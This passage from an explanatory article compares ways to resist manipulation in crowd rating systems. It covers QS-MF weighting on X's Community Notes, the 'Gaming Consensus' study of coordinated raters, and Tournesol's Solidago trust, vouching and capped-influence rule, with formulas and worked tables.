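The percentages make the protection look stronger than it is because they refer to squared shifts. In the largest attack, the typical shift fell only from 0.57 to 0.48 standard deviations. Protection was weakest when each attacker lied about only ten notes, probably because ten lies do little damage to an established record.

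Testing whether the scores are closer to the truth requires synthetic data. Goyal and colleagues kept the real pattern of who rated what and generated new ratings from known quality values. When 30% of raters were bad, the squared error was 0.194 under equal weights and 0.143 under QS-MF, a 26% reduction. That is close to the 30% reduction in variance that the efficiency formula predicts when the weights are known perfectly. But the simulated raters behaved much as the model assumes, with a sensitivity of 1 for good raters and 0 for bad ones.

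The baseline in all these tests was the core model with equal weights. Goyal and colleagues did not test a median, a trimmed mean or Huber's estimator on the ratings after removing the effect of viewpoint. Their baseline also lacked X's pass mark for raters, so the improvement over the system X uses could be smaller.

### "Gaming Consensus"

A hostile group can also try to get a bad note published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., ICML 2026) used historical data, without manipulating notes on the live platform, to measure how easily coordinated raters could make a poor note appear to have support from both sides. Fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality scores over the publication threshold. Under a more cautious assumption about the attackers, the figure was 7.0%. No note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" was vulnerable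 to an attack this small.

*Gaming Consensus* also found that a "not helpful" rating can, in unusual cases, raise a note's score, whereas adding a low score never raises a median.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which belongs to the same group as X, and Selvam interned there. They had no obvious incentive to exaggerate the weakness, but they have an interest in presenting the remedies as effective.

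Their main remedy is already in use on X. The system asks a sample of contributors to rate a note and calculates a second score from these ratings alone. If the second score differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note does not appear as helpful. Attackers can still rate any note, but they can't choose whom the system asks. Selvam and colleagues estimate that asking 1% of contributors would require an attacker to have 100 times as many accounts.

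Other safeguards check for accounts that rate the same notes suspiciously often and recalculate scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note also needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side. The 10.7% figure applies to the core model without these protections. The simulation also left out the honest ratings that a note attracts once it is visible, so the figure doesn't show how many notes somebody could manipulate on X today.

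### Trust and voting rights on Tournesol

Tournesol limits what each account can do without estimating how well its owner judges. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the software, which works in six steps:

1. Give each user a trust score based on verified email addresses and vouches from other users.
2. Turn trust into voting rights for each video.
3. Turn each user's comparisons into personal scores for videos.
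4. Put all users' scores on a common scale.
5. Combine the scores for each video under a per-contributor cap.
6. Convert the results to a scale from −100 to 100.

Users start with a trust score of 1 if their email address comes from an organisation where it is hard to create many accounts, such as the World Health Organization. Other users need somebody to vouch for them. User u's trust is

tᵤ = pᵤ + 0.8 × Σ tᵥ / (5 + kᵥ), with a maximum of 1

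where pᵤ is 1 for users with such an email address and 0 for others. The sum covers everyone who has vouched for u, and kᵥ is the number of people that voucher v has vouched for. A fully trusted user who vouches for one person gives them 0.8/6 = 0.13. Vouching for five people gives each of them 0.08, and vouching for 1,000 gives each less than 0.001. The 5 in the formula means that a second or third vouch takes little away from the first.

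Fake accounts can in turn vouch for each other, but they gain only limited trust this way. Hoang and colleagues prove that one user's vouches can add a total of at most 0.8/0.2 = 4 times that user's own trust across all other accounts. Accounts without a chain of vouches from a verified user have no trust.

Honest newcomers may also lack vouches, so the second step gives untrusted users limited voting rights. For each video, the system can give out extra voting rights totaling at most 2 plus 10% of the combined trust of the users who judged it. If ten fully trusted users have judged a video, the allowance is 3, which would give three users with no trust a full vote each, or 300 such users 0.01 each. Capped rules need this kind of limit on the combined weight of unverified accounts to resist Sybil attacks. Comparisons that users keep private count half as much as public ones, because outsiders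 can't audit them.

### Tournesol's capped rule

Users compare videos on a scale from −10 to 10, and a generalised Bradley–Terry model turns each user's comparisons into personal scores. Solidago then adapts the Mehestan algorithm to put these scores on a common scale, using the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1 as a reference. Some scores are more than 30 standard deviations from the mean, so Solidago standardises the scores with a robust measure of spread.

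To combine the scores, Solidago uses a variant of the quadratically regularised median with L = 0.1. A user with a full vote can therefore move a video's combined score by at most 0.1, which is about 10 points on the displayed scale if nobody else has judged the video. If only untrusted accounts have judged it, together they can move its score by about 20 points, however many there are.

The variant targets the 20th percentile instead of the median, because Tournesol is meant to favour videos that nearly everyone likes. Each score below the result gets four times the weight of one above it. The next table shows the effect when 100 fully trusted users give scores of +2 or −2. It ignores the uncertainty in their scores.

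| Users at +2 | Users at −2 | Regularised median | Tournesol's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.88 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| 80 | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 75 | 25 | 2.0 | −0.63 |

A fifth of trusted users can thus cancel a score of +2 from everybody else. In simulations of Community Notes, a coordinated group of about the same size could block notes it targeted. The similarity in size is a coincidence, but both systems are vulnerable because they require broad agreement, which lets a minority block an item whether its objections are sincere or hostile.

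Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated users. Untrustworthy users preferred the opposite of what the others broadly agreed on. With a small L, the results remained positively correlated with the true scores even when most users were untrustworthy. A larger L gave more accurate results when most users were trustworthy.

These simulations made the trust system's task easy. All users with verified addresses were trustworthy, and untrustworthy users received vouches only from each other, so the trust formula gave every untrustworthy user a trust score of zero. The simulations don't show what happens when an honest user vouches for an attacker or someone takes over a trusted account.

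There is less real-world evidence. Solidago has run on Tournesol since September 2023, and by September 2024 more than 10,000 active users had contributed over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Hoang and colleagues, most of whom belong to the association behind Tournesol, did not collect feedback systematically, but they report that several active users welcomed the change. The deployment shows that the method is practical at this scale, but it does not show that the scores are accurate.

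### Learned influence against capped influence

QS-MF and Solidago both give raters unequal influence, but they protect against different problems.

| | QS-MF | Solidago |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a rater's influence | How well past ratings track estimated quality | Verified address and vouches |
| New account without vouches | Full weight at first | Share of a limited allowance |
| Trusted rater who becomes careless | Weight falls over time | Keeps full voting rights |
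| Proven limit on the effect of one vote | None | 0.1 for a full vote |

Suppose 100 established raters have judged an item honestly, and an attacker then adds 1,000 new accounts. In QS-MF, each new account starts with about the same weight as an established rater, so together the new accounts outweigh the honest raters about ten to one. X's requirement of at least ten earlier ratings would delay such an attack. In Solidago, if the 100 raters are fully trusted, the new accounts share 12 votes and can shift the result by at most 1.2. But 1,000 honest newcomers would also share only 12 votes.

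QS-MF works better than Solidago when the problem is poor judgement by people whose identity is not in doubt. If 30 of the 100 established raters choose at random, QS-MF can gradually learn to discount them. Solidago gives them the same voting rights as everybody else because it doesn't measure how well they judge. A developer who employs a few hundred known annotators is closer to this case, while one who collects clicks from anonymous users is closer to the case of the 1,000 new accounts.

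Goyal and colleagues suggest having the penalty pull each weight towards 0 instead of 1, which would bring their method closer to Tournesol's. Raters would then have to earn their influence. They expect this to make manipulation harder but to slow the scoring of new notes, and they have not tested it.
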